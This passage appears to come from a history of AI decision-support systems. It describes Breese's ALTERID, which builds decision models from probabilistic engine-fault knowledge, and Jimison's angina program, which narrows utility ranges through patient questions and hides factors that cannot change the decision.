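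Wellman and colleagues proposed storing general knowledge instead and building a small decision model from it for each case. John Breese's program ALTERID works this way. One of its entries gives the probability of heavy smoke from a DC-10 engine as 0.75 with a bearing fault and 0.01 without one. When a user asks about a particular engine, ALTERID first tries to deduce the answer from definite facts. If it can't, it works backwards through its probabilistic entries, much as MYCIN did through its rules, and assembles a network of the factors that affect the answer. It can then find the decision with the best expected result.

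The model no longer has to cover situations that have not arisen, but somebody still has to write the general knowledge, including a probability for every combination of conditions in each entry. The program also has to select what goes into the model. A list of the reasons for replacing the engine would not reveal a factor that the program had left out, so a mechanic who knows that a spare plane is available is in the same position as the doctor in Gorry's research proposal.

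Henrion and colleagues accepted that every model is incomplete. They added a factor if it was likely to change the decision, not merely because it might be relevant. Holly Jimison of Stanford applied this test to patients with angina, the subject of Cohen's example. *A Representation of Uncertainty to Aid Insight into Decision Models* describes her program, which starts with a general model of chest pain and represents each uncertain probability or utility as a range of values. The patient's answers narrow the ranges. The more a factor affects the decision, the larger it appears on the screen, and the program hides factors that could not change the decision.

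The program orders its questions by comparing their value with the time and difficulty of answering them. The patient's age takes no effort to obtain, the number of blocks the patient walks each day takes a little, and the answers to a series of imaginary gambles take a lot. The program suggests stopping when the next question would take more time and effort than it is worth. It explains its advice by showing how the patient differs from a typical one. For example, an inactive patient may mind occasional angina less, which can make drugs a better choice than surgery. Jimison had few data on how different groups of patients felt about such outcomes, so an expert had to estimate the ranges for most of the utilities.
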